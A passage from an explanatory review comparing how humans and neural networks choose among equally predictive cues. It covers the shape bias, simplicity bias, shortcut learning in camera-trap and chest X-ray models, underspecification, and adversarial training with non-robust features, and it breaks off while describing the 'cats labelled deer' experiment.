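The added 1 prevents any value from starting with a probability of zero. For a new image, the learner multiplies these probabilities across all the features and compares the categories. It used both cues in every experiment, which neither the adults nor the networks did. But this learner still relied on assumptions, because the researchers had to decide what counts as one property, as with Watanabe's ducklings. They gave it a list of features in which "shape" was a single item with five possible values.

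The comparison with the networks is limited because they trained on 2,000 images repeatedly until they stopped improving, while the adults saw 300 images for one second each. The researchers acknowledge that some people might have switched cues with much more training, for instance to patch size. However, they found the same pattern in three network architectures and in a network first trained on images designed to make it rely on shape. That network used shape more readily but still preferred another cue when that cue was more reliable, even when the researchers froze all its layers except the last.

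### Built in, learned, or a limit on attention

Researchers disagree about where the human preference comes from. It varies a good deal between languages and cultures, which is evidence against the possibility that people are born with it. Speakers of Japanese, Mandarin and Yucatec Maya show it less than English speakers, and people bilingual in English and Mandarin showed it when the task was in English but not when it was in Mandarin.

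In *The origins of the shape bias*, Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues (2022) compared people in the United States with the Tsimane', an indigenous group in the Bolivian Amazon who live by small-scale farming. They reasoned that the function of manufactured objects, such as cups and toothbrushes, determines their shape but not their colour or material, whereas shape is less decisive for plants, stones and edible roots. Children who grow up with fewer manufactured objects should therefore rely less on shape.

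Each participant saw one solid object, heard a made-up name for it, and pointed to another object they thought had the same name. One choice matched the first object in shape, one in material and one in colour. The 30 American children tended to choose by shape, but the 37 Tsimane' children did not. To check whether the Tsimane' children understood the task, the researchers added an object that had nothing in common with the first. The children avoided it but still showed no preference for shape over material or colour. Adults in the two countries differed in the same way.

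This is fairly good evidence that experience matters, but not that manufactured objects are the cause. The two groups also differ in language, schooling and familiarity with tests, and the researchers say they cannot yet separate the effect of the objects people see from the effect of the words they use for them. Each participant had only one trial, with rather simple shapes.

If a network can learn a concept from photographs alone, there is less reason to think people are born with it. In *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) tested this using five networks that had been trained to label photographs. The test covered 43 concepts, such as symmetry and parallel lines, and for each one the networks had to pick which of six pictures did not fit. The best network was right 40% of the time, compared with about 17%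 for guessing. It did well and badly on roughly the same kinds of concept as people did, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.60.

The paper contrasts the 40% with 90.7% for the Mundurucu, another Amazonian people, and 62.8% for American children aged three to six. The last two figures are not comparable with the 40%, because they are the shares of the 43 concepts (39 and 27) on which each group did better than chance. The paper therefore gives some support to the idea that such concepts are learned, but it does not show how far the network falls short of people, or that infants learn the concepts the way a network does.

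Those who think the preference is learned also disagree about what children learn. Smith, Jones and Landau (1996), in *Naming in young children*, argue for a "dumb" process in which children hear "this is a ..." so often while looking at things with a characteristic shape that the phrase itself comes to draw their attention to certain properties, much as adults automatically read printed words.

In a series of experiments, researchers showed three-year-olds and adults invented gadgets, each with a large base and smaller attached parts. In the first experiment, 12 children and 12 adults decided which other objects had the same name, without being told what the gadgets did. Both groups accepted objects with the same parts on a different base, but not objects with different parts on the same base. In later experiments, the researchers demonstrated a function that depended on either the base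 or the parts. Adults took the function into account both when they named objects and when they judged which ones were alike, but children did so only when they judged likeness. The children's naming did change when the researchers made the base larger and so more noticeable.

*How Specific is the Shape Bias?* supports a rival view, that children treat shape as a sign of what kind of thing an object is. If children prefer shape only because hearing a name automatically draws their attention to it, the preference should disappear when no name is used. But three-year-olds also chose by shape when asked to pick an object "of the same kind". A purely verbal habit doesn't explain this well, although the word "kind" could itself have become a cue for shape.

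Malhotra and colleagues propose a different explanation, at least for adults. Someone learning that a red segment means category 1 may have to remember the colours of all five segments and compare them with those in earlier images. That is more than most people can hold in mind, while overall shape or colour takes little memory. Networks have no such limit, and can even learn to sort patterns of random noise into a thousand categories.

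In their results, people could learn patch size when it was the only cue but ignored it when there was a shape, which looks like a preference. They could not learn the single patch or segment in any condition, which looks like a limit. A preference may well come from experience, but a limit on memory probably does not. Tsimane' adults would make an informative comparison. If they learned patch size even when a shape was present, but failed on the single patch and segment as other adults do, that would fit this division. If they learned all three, that would count against a general human limit.

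Another way to separate the explanations is to change what a learner sees in early life. Researchers can hardly do this with children beyond a few weeks of play, but they can with networks, and they have trained some on images in the order a child might encounter them.

### Rats and people on the same task

If eyes and a brain were enough to make humans sort objects the way they do, other mammals should sort them similarly. Eleven rats and 45 people learned to tell apart two artificial objects. One was concave with three spheres in a row, and the other was convex with three spheres that were not aligned. The experimenters then rotated the objects, moved them, changed their size and lit them from other directions.

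Across nine tests with new pictures, people were right 94% of the time and rats 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The pairs of pictures that people found difficult were mostly not the ones that rats found difficult, with a correlation in difficulty of only 0.18. Given the random variation in the data, two species with identical strategies could have reached about 0.60.

The experimenters had also used a convolutional network to pick some of the pairs. Early layers respond to simple local properties, and later layers combine these into more complex ones. The rats did better on pairs that the early layers separated well (65%) than on pairs that needed the later layers (56%), while people did better on the pairs that needed the later layers. The rats' success also depended partly on how bright the pictures were.

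So mammals can learn the same visual task using different strategies. Some of the difference probably reflects the rats' poorer eyesight, which makes fine contours less useful to them. But the rats still solved the task, using a strategy that people did not.

### Measuring what a person expects

People often cannot say which properties they rely on, so researchers need indirect ways to measure a prior. One of them, reverse correlation, starts with noise. An observer looks at thousands of pictures with random specks added and says each time whether the picture shows, for example, a cat or a dog. If the observer goes by pointed ears, specks that happen to suggest a pointed ear will produce the answer "cat" slightly more often. No single answer reveals this, but the average of many does. With A and B as the two categories, the estimated template is

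c = (μ_AA + μ_BA) − (μ_AB + μ_BB)

Here μ_BA is the average of the pictures that belonged to B but that the observer called A, and the other averages are defined the same way. The template is positive where brightness made the observer say A and negative where it made the observer say B.

*Learning visual biases from human imagination* (Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues, 2015) used no real pictures, so that the result would not depend on anyone's choice of photographs. Because random pixels almost never look like anything, the researchers drew random values for the features that computer-vision programs use and turned each set of values into a picture. They made 150,000 of these pictures and paid online workers to say which ones looked like a car, a television or some other object. The template for each object was the average of the "yes" pictures minus the average of the "no" pictures.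 None of the pictures showed a car, but the template for "car" looked like a blurred vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky.

The same method also revealed differences between groups of people. When the workers looked for sports balls, the average was red for those in India and orange or brown for those in the United States. The researchers suggest that the Indian workers were thinking of cricket balls and the American workers of basketballs or American footballs.

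They also used the templates to find objects in real photographs. Average precision, a common score for this task, is high when the program ranks the photographs that contain the object near the top. With features from a neural network, the template for "car" scored 27.5, against 7.3 for chance, and the one for "television" scored 23.8, against 2.6. The template for "bottle" scored only 6.0, against 4.5, apparently because it gave high scores to anything blue.

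A template of this kind mixes several things. The road and sky in the car template are probably there because cars are usually on roads, but few people think something must be on a road to be a car. The network that supplied the features had learned from labelled photographs, so some of the structure may not come from the workers, although templates with older, hand-designed features also beat chance. Reverse correlation also measures what people expect of a category they already know, which is not quite the same as what they would assume about a new one.

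For new categories, researchers can use a method called iterated learning, which resembles the game of Chinese whispers. One person learns a category from a few examples and then labels some new ones. These labels become the examples for the next person, and so on. Suppose that each person settles on a rule with a probability equal to its plausibility after seeing the examples. For two people in succession, the chance that one holds rule h and the next holds rule k is then

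Σ P(examples) × P(h | examples) × P(k | examples)

once the chain has settled down, where the sum runs over all possible sets of examples. Swapping h and k changes nothing, so changes from h to k are exactly as common as changes from k to h. The balance holds when each rule turns up as often as its prior probability. If everyone in the chain had the prior of the person in the earlier example, about 90 in 100 would end up with "ears", 9 with "fur" and 1 with "background", whatever the first person had learned.

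The method works only if people sometimes choose a less plausible rule. If they always choose the most plausible one, the chain will exaggerate their preferences. The method also assumes that people weigh the evidence for every rule, which the adults in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments evidently did not do.

### Expecting a machine to decide the same way

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people who know nothing about how an image classifier works expect it to make the decisions they would make. Developers sometimes supply a heat map that marks the parts of a picture that affected the classifier's answer. According to the theory, people interpret the map by comparing it with the parts they would have marked themselves, and the more the two differ, the less they expect the classifier to agree with them. The researchers asked participants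 to predict a classifier's answers, and the theory matched those predictions quantitatively.

People can easily keep such an expectation after seeing a long run of correct answers. In the *Feature blindness* experiments, both adults and networks did well on new images with the familiar combination of cues. Someone who had learned the shapes and then watched a network sort these images would have had no reason to suspect it was using a single patch. The difference appeared only on images that showed just one of the cues or combined the shape of one category with the patch of another.

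## What makes a network prefer one rule to another

In the *Feature blindness* experiments, networks relied more on a coloured patch than on a figure's shape, even when both predicted the category perfectly. Accuracy therefore cannot explain the preference, which must come from the networks' inductive bias. This bias has five main sources: the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the loss (the quantity that the optimiser reduces) and data augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures).

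### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers test what one of these factors contributes by changing it and keeping the others fixed. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) did this for the architecture in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They made artificial data with two cues, one covering a much larger range of numbers than the other, and varied only the operation between a network's layers. With a linear operation, the networks used the two cues roughly as a statistically optimal classifier would. With either of two common non-linear operations, they relied too heavily on the cue with the larger range, and adding layers made this worse.

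Researchers can vary the starting weights by repeating the same training from another random draw or by drawing them from a wider range. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights* showed that the effect of these weights is hard to separate completely from that of the architecture.

The optimiser is usually some form of stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of pictures, calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers can isolate its effect by comparing trained networks with networks whose weights are drawn at random and kept only if they fit the training set. This comparison underlies the earlier finding that training arrives at rules about as often as Bayes' rule predicts from the prior of an untrained network. On those problems, the optimiser seems to add little to the preferences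 the network had before training.

The loss matters because it determines when learning stops. For two classes, the usual loss (cross-entropy) on one picture is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m measures how far the score lies on the correct side. The picture's push on the weights is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the network is undecided (m = 0) and 0.007 when m = 5. Once a network confidently classifies the training pictures by fur, those pictures put hardly any pressure on it to learn about ears as well. In the simplified model of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, ears lowered the loss by the same 0.3 however much the classifier already used another feature. Hermann and colleagues cite a theoretical account by Pezeshki and others in which a network trained to minimise cross-entropy learns only some of the predictive features.

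Data augmentation is the most direct of the five. The designers flip, crop or recolour the training pictures at random and keep the labels the same. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) notes that this strongly encourages a network to use features that survive those changes. Someone who recolours the pictures has decided that colour should not determine the label, so augmentation gives the network a little of the human prior.

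### Networks that ignored everything but the simplest cue

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to form the boundary between two classes, where fewer pieces mean a simpler rule. For example, if a cue is a single number, one cut separates cats from dogs when all cats have positive values and all dogs have negative ones, but four cuts are needed when cats and dogs occupy five alternating bands.

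In one of the researchers' artificial datasets, each example had one simple cue and 49 complex ones, and any of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly. After training the networks, the researchers shuffled a cue's values among the examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex cues at once changed neither the networks' accuracy nor their confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex cues. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple cue, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

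The researchers then tested images closer to photographs. Each had a handwritten digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 picture in the bottom half. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified the images by the digit alone, and replacing the vehicles with random ones did not change their answers. The vehicles alone would have been nearly enough to classify the images, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy at telling cars from trucks.

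The networks' preference for the simple cue did more than break ties between equally reliable cues. Shah and colleagues also made the simple cue less reliable, so that it could give the right answer at most 95% of the time, while each of many seven-band cues was still always right. The networks kept relying on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a cue that would have explained them. An extensive search over optimiser settings did not help.

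This evidence comes from images with a digit attached, unlike ordinary photographs, and the researchers only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that such evidence tends to come from partly artificial images because there is no general definition of a feature, and in these images the features are at least fairly clear. They give a rigorous definition and establish simplicity bias under it, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

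### Smooth rules come first

A related tendency, spectral bias, is that networks learn the slowly changing parts of a rule first, according to work by Rahaman and others that *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) summarises. Mathematicians describe these parts by writing the rule's score as a sum of waves, some of which change slowly as the input changes and some quickly. A rule with seven alternating bands needs faster waves than a rule with one cut, which is mostly slow waves.

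Here, "smooth" describes the rule, not the picture. A rule that detects very fine speckle is smooth if its score rises steadily as the speckle gets stronger. Spectral bias therefore does not lead a network to prefer large, blurry shapes, though the name might suggest that it does.

Theory explains fairly well the order in which very wide networks learn. Their training error splits into components, each of which shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the component's rate. If a smooth component has ten times the rate of a jagged one, 63% of the jagged error remains when the smooth error has fallen to 1% of its initial value. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) applies this theory to shortcuts and identifies them as the components with the highest rates.

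The bias can do harm even when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* argues that a network can perform worse on one group of examples than on another, even when the dataset has equal numbers of both, merely because the first group is more complex for the network.

### A preference that exists before training

A network with random weights is much more likely to compute a simple rule than a complicated one. This preference could explain why trained networks generalise, but so could some other property of the network. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the journal version of the 2023 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) test this by weakening the preference. In networks that use the non-linear operation tanh, drawing the starting weights from a wider range makes the output more erratic and reduces the preference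 for simple rules.

The researchers tested both kinds of network on the rules over seven yes/no properties described earlier. When the true rule was simple, the networks with the weaker tilt did significantly worse. They typically settled on rules more complicated than the true one, while the ordinary networks settled on rules that were slightly too simple. When the true rule was very complex, both kinds did badly.

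The result is surprising because even the weaker tilt was enormous. The researchers estimate that it made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule. This was not enough because complicated rules are so numerous. If K is the length in bits of the shortest description of a rule, there are roughly 2^K rules of complexity K. A prior of 2^(−K) for each rule exactly cancels this growth, so every level of complexity gets the same total probability. If the prior falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the rules with K = 100 are together 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as probable as the rules with K = 20, although each of them is much less probable.

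"Simple" here describes the rule, not the size of the network. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the model that generalised best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

The evidence from images is less direct. Widening the range of the starting weights also made networks worse at classifying handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, but not all the calculations done for the small problem are feasible for problems this large. The experiments also used plain networks, without the convolutional design that most image classifiers had at the time.

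Mingard and colleagues limit their claim to why large networks generalise at all, and leave open why some generalise better than others. They accept that the optimiser can add useful biases, probably by letting a network develop new features during training, and they suspect that these biases account for much of the recent progress in large models. The limitation is serious for a network learning to tell cats from dogs, because we cannot predict from a general preference for simple rules whether the network will rely on ears or fur.

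### How well a cue predicts and how easy it is to extract

A cue's predictivity and availability both affect whether a network will use it. Predictivity is how often the cue gives the right label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Ilyas and colleagues' argument is about predictivity, and most of what their simplified model leaves out concerns availability.

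Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a way to estimate availability before training. They showed pictures of coloured, textured shapes to an untrained network and checked how accurately a simple linear classifier could read off each property from the network's upper layers. Colour was the easiest to read off, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these properties both predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, in the same order. In some cases the losing property became harder to read off than it had been before training. (In photographs, networks have often favoured texture over shape, so the order depends on the pictures.)

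In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on inputs of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each input contained an easy cue, which a single layer could extract, and the second half contained a difficult one, which required comparing several values. The difficult cue gave the right label 90% of the time, but the networks preferred the easy cue even when it was right only 80% of the time. If the two cues err independently, then when they disagree the odds are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 9 to 4, that the difficult one is right, so a learner that maximized accuracy would always follow it.

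Hermann and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. In their data, a cue's values scatter around +μ for one class and −μ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so a larger μ means a more predictive cue. Before the cue enters the network, the researchers multiply it by a factor a, its amplification. In a picture, this might correspond to a cue that covers more pixels. One of their settings looks like this:

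| Cue | Accuracy on its own | μ | Amplification a | a × μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended cue | 90% | 1.28 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Rival cue | 85% | 1.04 | 64 | 66.3 |

The two cues also have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The best possible classifier gives the intended cue about two and a half times the weight of the rival and is right 90.7% of the time. Amplification makes no difference to this classifier, because it can divide the rival cue by 64. But the researchers prove that a simplified non-linear network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger a × μ. Here that is the rival by a wide margin, since an amplification of about 1.24 (1.28 / 1.04) would be enough to match the intended cue. The corresponding theorem for a linear network is that amplification has no effect.

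The proof assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer and uses some approximations. It gives the direction of the preference but not its strength. Experiments with real networks showed a preference in the same direction. At an amplification of 64, the networks relied too much on the 85% cue, and deeper networks did so more.

Researchers trained ResNet-18, a common image network, to classify images containing a circle and a square, whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was larger by a factor of four, the network relied too much on its colour, even when the square's colour was more reliable. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than animals do, which could be one reason networks use backgrounds to classify animals. The researchers also trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds. Making the birds larger, deleting patches of the background and removing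 its colour each made the networks better at recognising birds in front of the wrong background.

Outside such experiments, it is harder to separate a cue's availability from its predictiveness. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the true label. When a network learns a cue easily, part of the reason may therefore be that the cue is predictive.

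### Animals recognised by place

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails where the intended rule would still work. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example in which a commercial image-recognition service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the service's top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

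A few photographs are weak evidence, so the researchers turned to camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. These cameras never move, so the background hardly changes, and nobody chooses what to photograph. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest and tested it on pictures from the same places on other days and from nine new places with the same kinds of animals.

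| Pictures | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the animal and its immediate surroundings | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Each camera location had its own mixture of species. If most of the bobcats in the training set were photographed near one bush, the bush predicts "bobcat", including in test pictures from the same camera. This explains part of the gap in error between new and familiar locations, but not all of it. Cropping out most of the background shrank the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error at new locations was still more than twice the error at familiar ones. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between locations, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

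More pictures of the same kind helped little, as one would expect from the example of indoor cats and outdoor dogs. Training on all the available cropped pictures instead of half of them raised accuracy at new places only from 83.0% to 83.4%. Networks developed since 2018 have the same problem. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) still lists poor performance at new locations among the field's open challenges, and *WildIng* (2026) uses the same collection to test models under a change of region.

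### Pneumonia recognised by hospital

The X-ray study that Mądry quoted in his lecture gives stronger evidence, because its researchers controlled how useful the shortcut was. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

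The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two. But ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given 0.861. The network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. On the Indiana images, it was 0.815.

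A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough alone to identify the source.

A network can detect the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia network did. To test this, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each source varied.

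| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better on familiar sources and generally worse in Indiana. The network with the lowest test score on familiar sources did best in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the contrast in the first two rows is too large to be explained by this imprecision.

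A model's accuracy can drop on new data because it learned a shortcut or because the new data is harder. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of images and 0.67 on another from the same institution. Finding out which explanation applies would require an experiment like the one with the five training sets.

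### Equal scores, different rules

In the unbalanced hospital data, using the shortcut improves the test score, so any network that maximises this score should learn it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem. Often many rules get practically the same test score, including some that would work well elsewhere, and the training procedure provides no basis for choosing among them. They call such a procedure underspecified. The rule a network learns can then depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random steps.

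The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early cases grow at the rate β − 1/D. If the early data show a rate of 0.2, then β = 0.3 and D = 10 fit exactly as well as β = 0.7 and D = 2. The model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, but less than 5% with the second. More early data would not distinguish the two pairs, and a program that fits the model will return whichever is closer to its starting point.

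Something similar happened with real genetic data, when the researchers built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants fall into groups that nearly always occur together, and each model used a different selection of variants from these groups. The models were about equally accurate on British people like those in the training set, but their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds. A model's accuracy on the first group of people barely predicted its accuracy on the second (a rank correlation of 0.135).

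D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. All the copies had an accuracy of about 75.9%, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points. They conclude that such scores leave substantial ambiguity about how a network will perform under a distribution shift. They found underspecification in every application they examined, although they say the evidence was subtler in some.

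This seems to conflict with the evidence for simplicity bias, which suggests that networks reliably find the same easy cue. Crawford and colleagues note that, for many architectures and tasks, networks with different starting weights converge on very similar boundaries between classes, and they build a method on that assumption. The two findings are compatible if the seed matters mainly where no cue is clearly the easiest. Hermann and Lampinen have some evidence for this, since networks that learned an easy cue were more similar between runs than networks that learned a difficult one. Two networks can also agree on nearly all ordinary pictures and still disagree on unusual ones, which are the kind D'Amour and colleagues examined.

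### Simple for whom?

A network with a strong simplicity bias can still learn a different rule from the one people use, even though people favour simple rules too. A preference for simplicity mainly excludes contrived rules like grue. How a learner ranks rules based on ears, fur or backgrounds depends on what it can do in one step.

Researchers measure simplicity in different ways. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces in a boundary, Mingard and colleagues measure how far they can compress a list of the rule's answers, and Hermann and Lampinen test what they can decode from an untrained network. The last measure explicitly depends on the learner. The other two also depend on a choice of terms, since a boundary that is straight in one description of the pictures may be jagged in another, as with green and grue.

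The length of a rule's description depends on the language used. Translating from one language into another adds at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the rule, so the choice of language hardly matters for very long descriptions. It can matter a great deal for shorter ones, such as rules for telling cats from dogs. Suppose a person who already has concepts for body parts needs 5 bits to specify "ears" and 8 to specify "fur". With a prior of 2^(−K), where K is the description length in bits, the person favours ears by 2³, or 8 to 1. Suppose a network that starts from pixels needs 260 bits for ears and 200 for fur. With the same prior, it favours fur by 2⁶⁰ to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show that two learners can both prefer short descriptions and disagree about which rule is shorter.

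In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, adults kept using shape even when a patch was more reliable, much as Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a cue that was 95% reliable when perfect ones were available. Both favoured an easy cue over a more reliable one, but people and networks found different cues easy. A patch in a fixed place is about the easiest thing for a network to read from an array of pixels, yet people never learned to use it. The colour of a whole figure was easy for both, and people and networks agreed more often when that was the cue.

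*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends a prior against very simple solutions to hard problems. Object recognition took millions of years to evolve and puzzled engineers for decades, so a very simple rule that appears to solve it is probably a shortcut. The paper uses a low-capacity network to detect such rules. If that network does well on a dataset, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

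## Predictive features that people cannot see

The shortcuts described so far, such as pastures, metal tokens and coloured patches, are visible to anyone who knows where to look. The patterns that Mądry's group had in mind are too faint for people to notice. To test whether they predict the label, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose labels almost all looked wrong to a person. The networks still classified ordinary pictures far better than chance. This is the best evidence so far that a learner can tell cats from dogs without the features people rely on.

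### Useful, robust and non-robust features

With features rescaled and the two labels written as +1 and −1, as before, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some ρ greater than 0. In words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. Now suppose that an adversary can add a change δ to each picture, taken from a set Δ of small changes, and always picks the one that does the most damage. The feature is γ-robustly useful if it still tends to agree with the label:

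E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

for some γ greater than 0. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but under attack its average agreement with the label falls below zero. It helps with ordinary pictures and misleads on perturbed ones. People choose the set Δ, usually so that it contains only changes they would barely notice. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends partly on human eyesight.

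For example, suppose ear shape is a number that averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a variance of 1 within each class, and a faint texture averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a variance of 0.001. The texture's averages are ten times smaller, but it varies so little within each class that it separates cats from dogs much better. After rescaling, ear shape has a usefulness of 0.71 and the texture 0.95. If an adversary can shift either cue by 0.2, the usefulness of ear shape falls only to 0.57, which makes it a robust feature. The usefulness of the texture falls to −0.95, so it is a useful but non-robust feature.

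### Why the most accurate classifier is fragile

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model of this kind, in which the cues follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each class. If the cues are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. That gives 1 / 1 = 1 for ear shape and 0.1 / 0.001 = 100 for the texture:

score = 1 × ears + 100 × texture

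The average cat scores 1 + 10 = 11. Cats' scores have a variance of 1² × 1 + 100² × 0.001 = 11, so the standard deviation is about 3.3. The average cat is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations above the boundary at zero, and the classifier is right about 99.95% of the time, compared with 84% if it used ear shape alone.

A shift of 0.2 changes the typical cat's texture from +0.1 to −0.1 and its score from 11 to −9, so the classifier labels it "dog". If an adversary makes such a shift in every picture, accuracy drops to 0.3%. Yet these weights give the highest possible accuracy on unperturbed pictures, so there is no bug to fix.

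### Training against an adversary

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst allowed change:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of training pictures, the program starts with the inner part. It changes each picture slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, reduces the total change if it exceeds the limit, and repeats this several times. Then it adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures, which keep their original labels. It has to compute new perturbations for every batch because the network keeps changing.

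For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used seven such steps and limited the length of the total change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, here between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, would alter each number by about 0.009, or just over two levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

In the model with two cues, adversarial training leaves the averages alone, but makes the classifier act as if each variance σ² were larger. According to a theorem in the paper, the new variance is

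½σ² + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + ¼σ⁴)

where 1/λ grows with the size of the allowed change. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variance of ear shape rises from 1 to 1.19, while that of the texture rises from 0.001 to 0.1105, more than a hundredfold. The weights become 1 / 1.19 = 0.84 and 0.1 / 0.1105 = 0.90. A typical cat now scores 0.84 + 0.09 = 0.93. After the shift in texture it scores 0.84 − 0.09 = 0.75, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

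| Classifier | Weight of ears | Weight of texture | Accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.2 in the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 100 | 99.95% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training, 1/λ = 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 87% | 81% |
| Ear shape only | 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

The adversarially trained classifier makes far more errors on ordinary pictures because it has nearly stopped using the better cue. The paper describes adversarial training as a way to enforce a prior on the features a classifier learns. The designers set that prior by deciding which changes should not matter.

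The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, because the theorem solves a slightly simplified problem and gives bounds on λ rather than an exact value. Results for normally distributed data also may not hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier can reach perfect accuracy on normally distributed data even if an arbitrarily strong adversary has perturbed its training examples so much that almost all of them are in effect mislabelled, but this does not happen with CIFAR-10.

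On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%, a smaller loss than in the two-cue model, and raised accuracy under attacks of length 0.5 from zero to 70.9%. Robustness may also require more data. In his slides, Mądry cites a theorem by Schmidt and others about an artificial problem in which one example is enough for more than 99% ordinary accuracy. To do much better than chance under attack on that problem, a learner needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of values in each picture.

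### Cats labelled "deer"

The two-cue model shows that useful, non-robust features are possible. To find out whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture. In one version of the experiment, the target is random. In the other, it is always the next class on the list, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog gets "frog".
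3. Perturb each picture so that the network assigns it to the target class, keeping the change within a length of 0.5. To a person, the cat still looks like a cat.
4. Replace the correct label with the target, so that the cat now has the label "deer".
5. Train a new network on these pictures and labels, again in the ordinary way.
6. Test the new network on untouched pictures with their correct labels.

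The researchers did this with CIFAR-10 and with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

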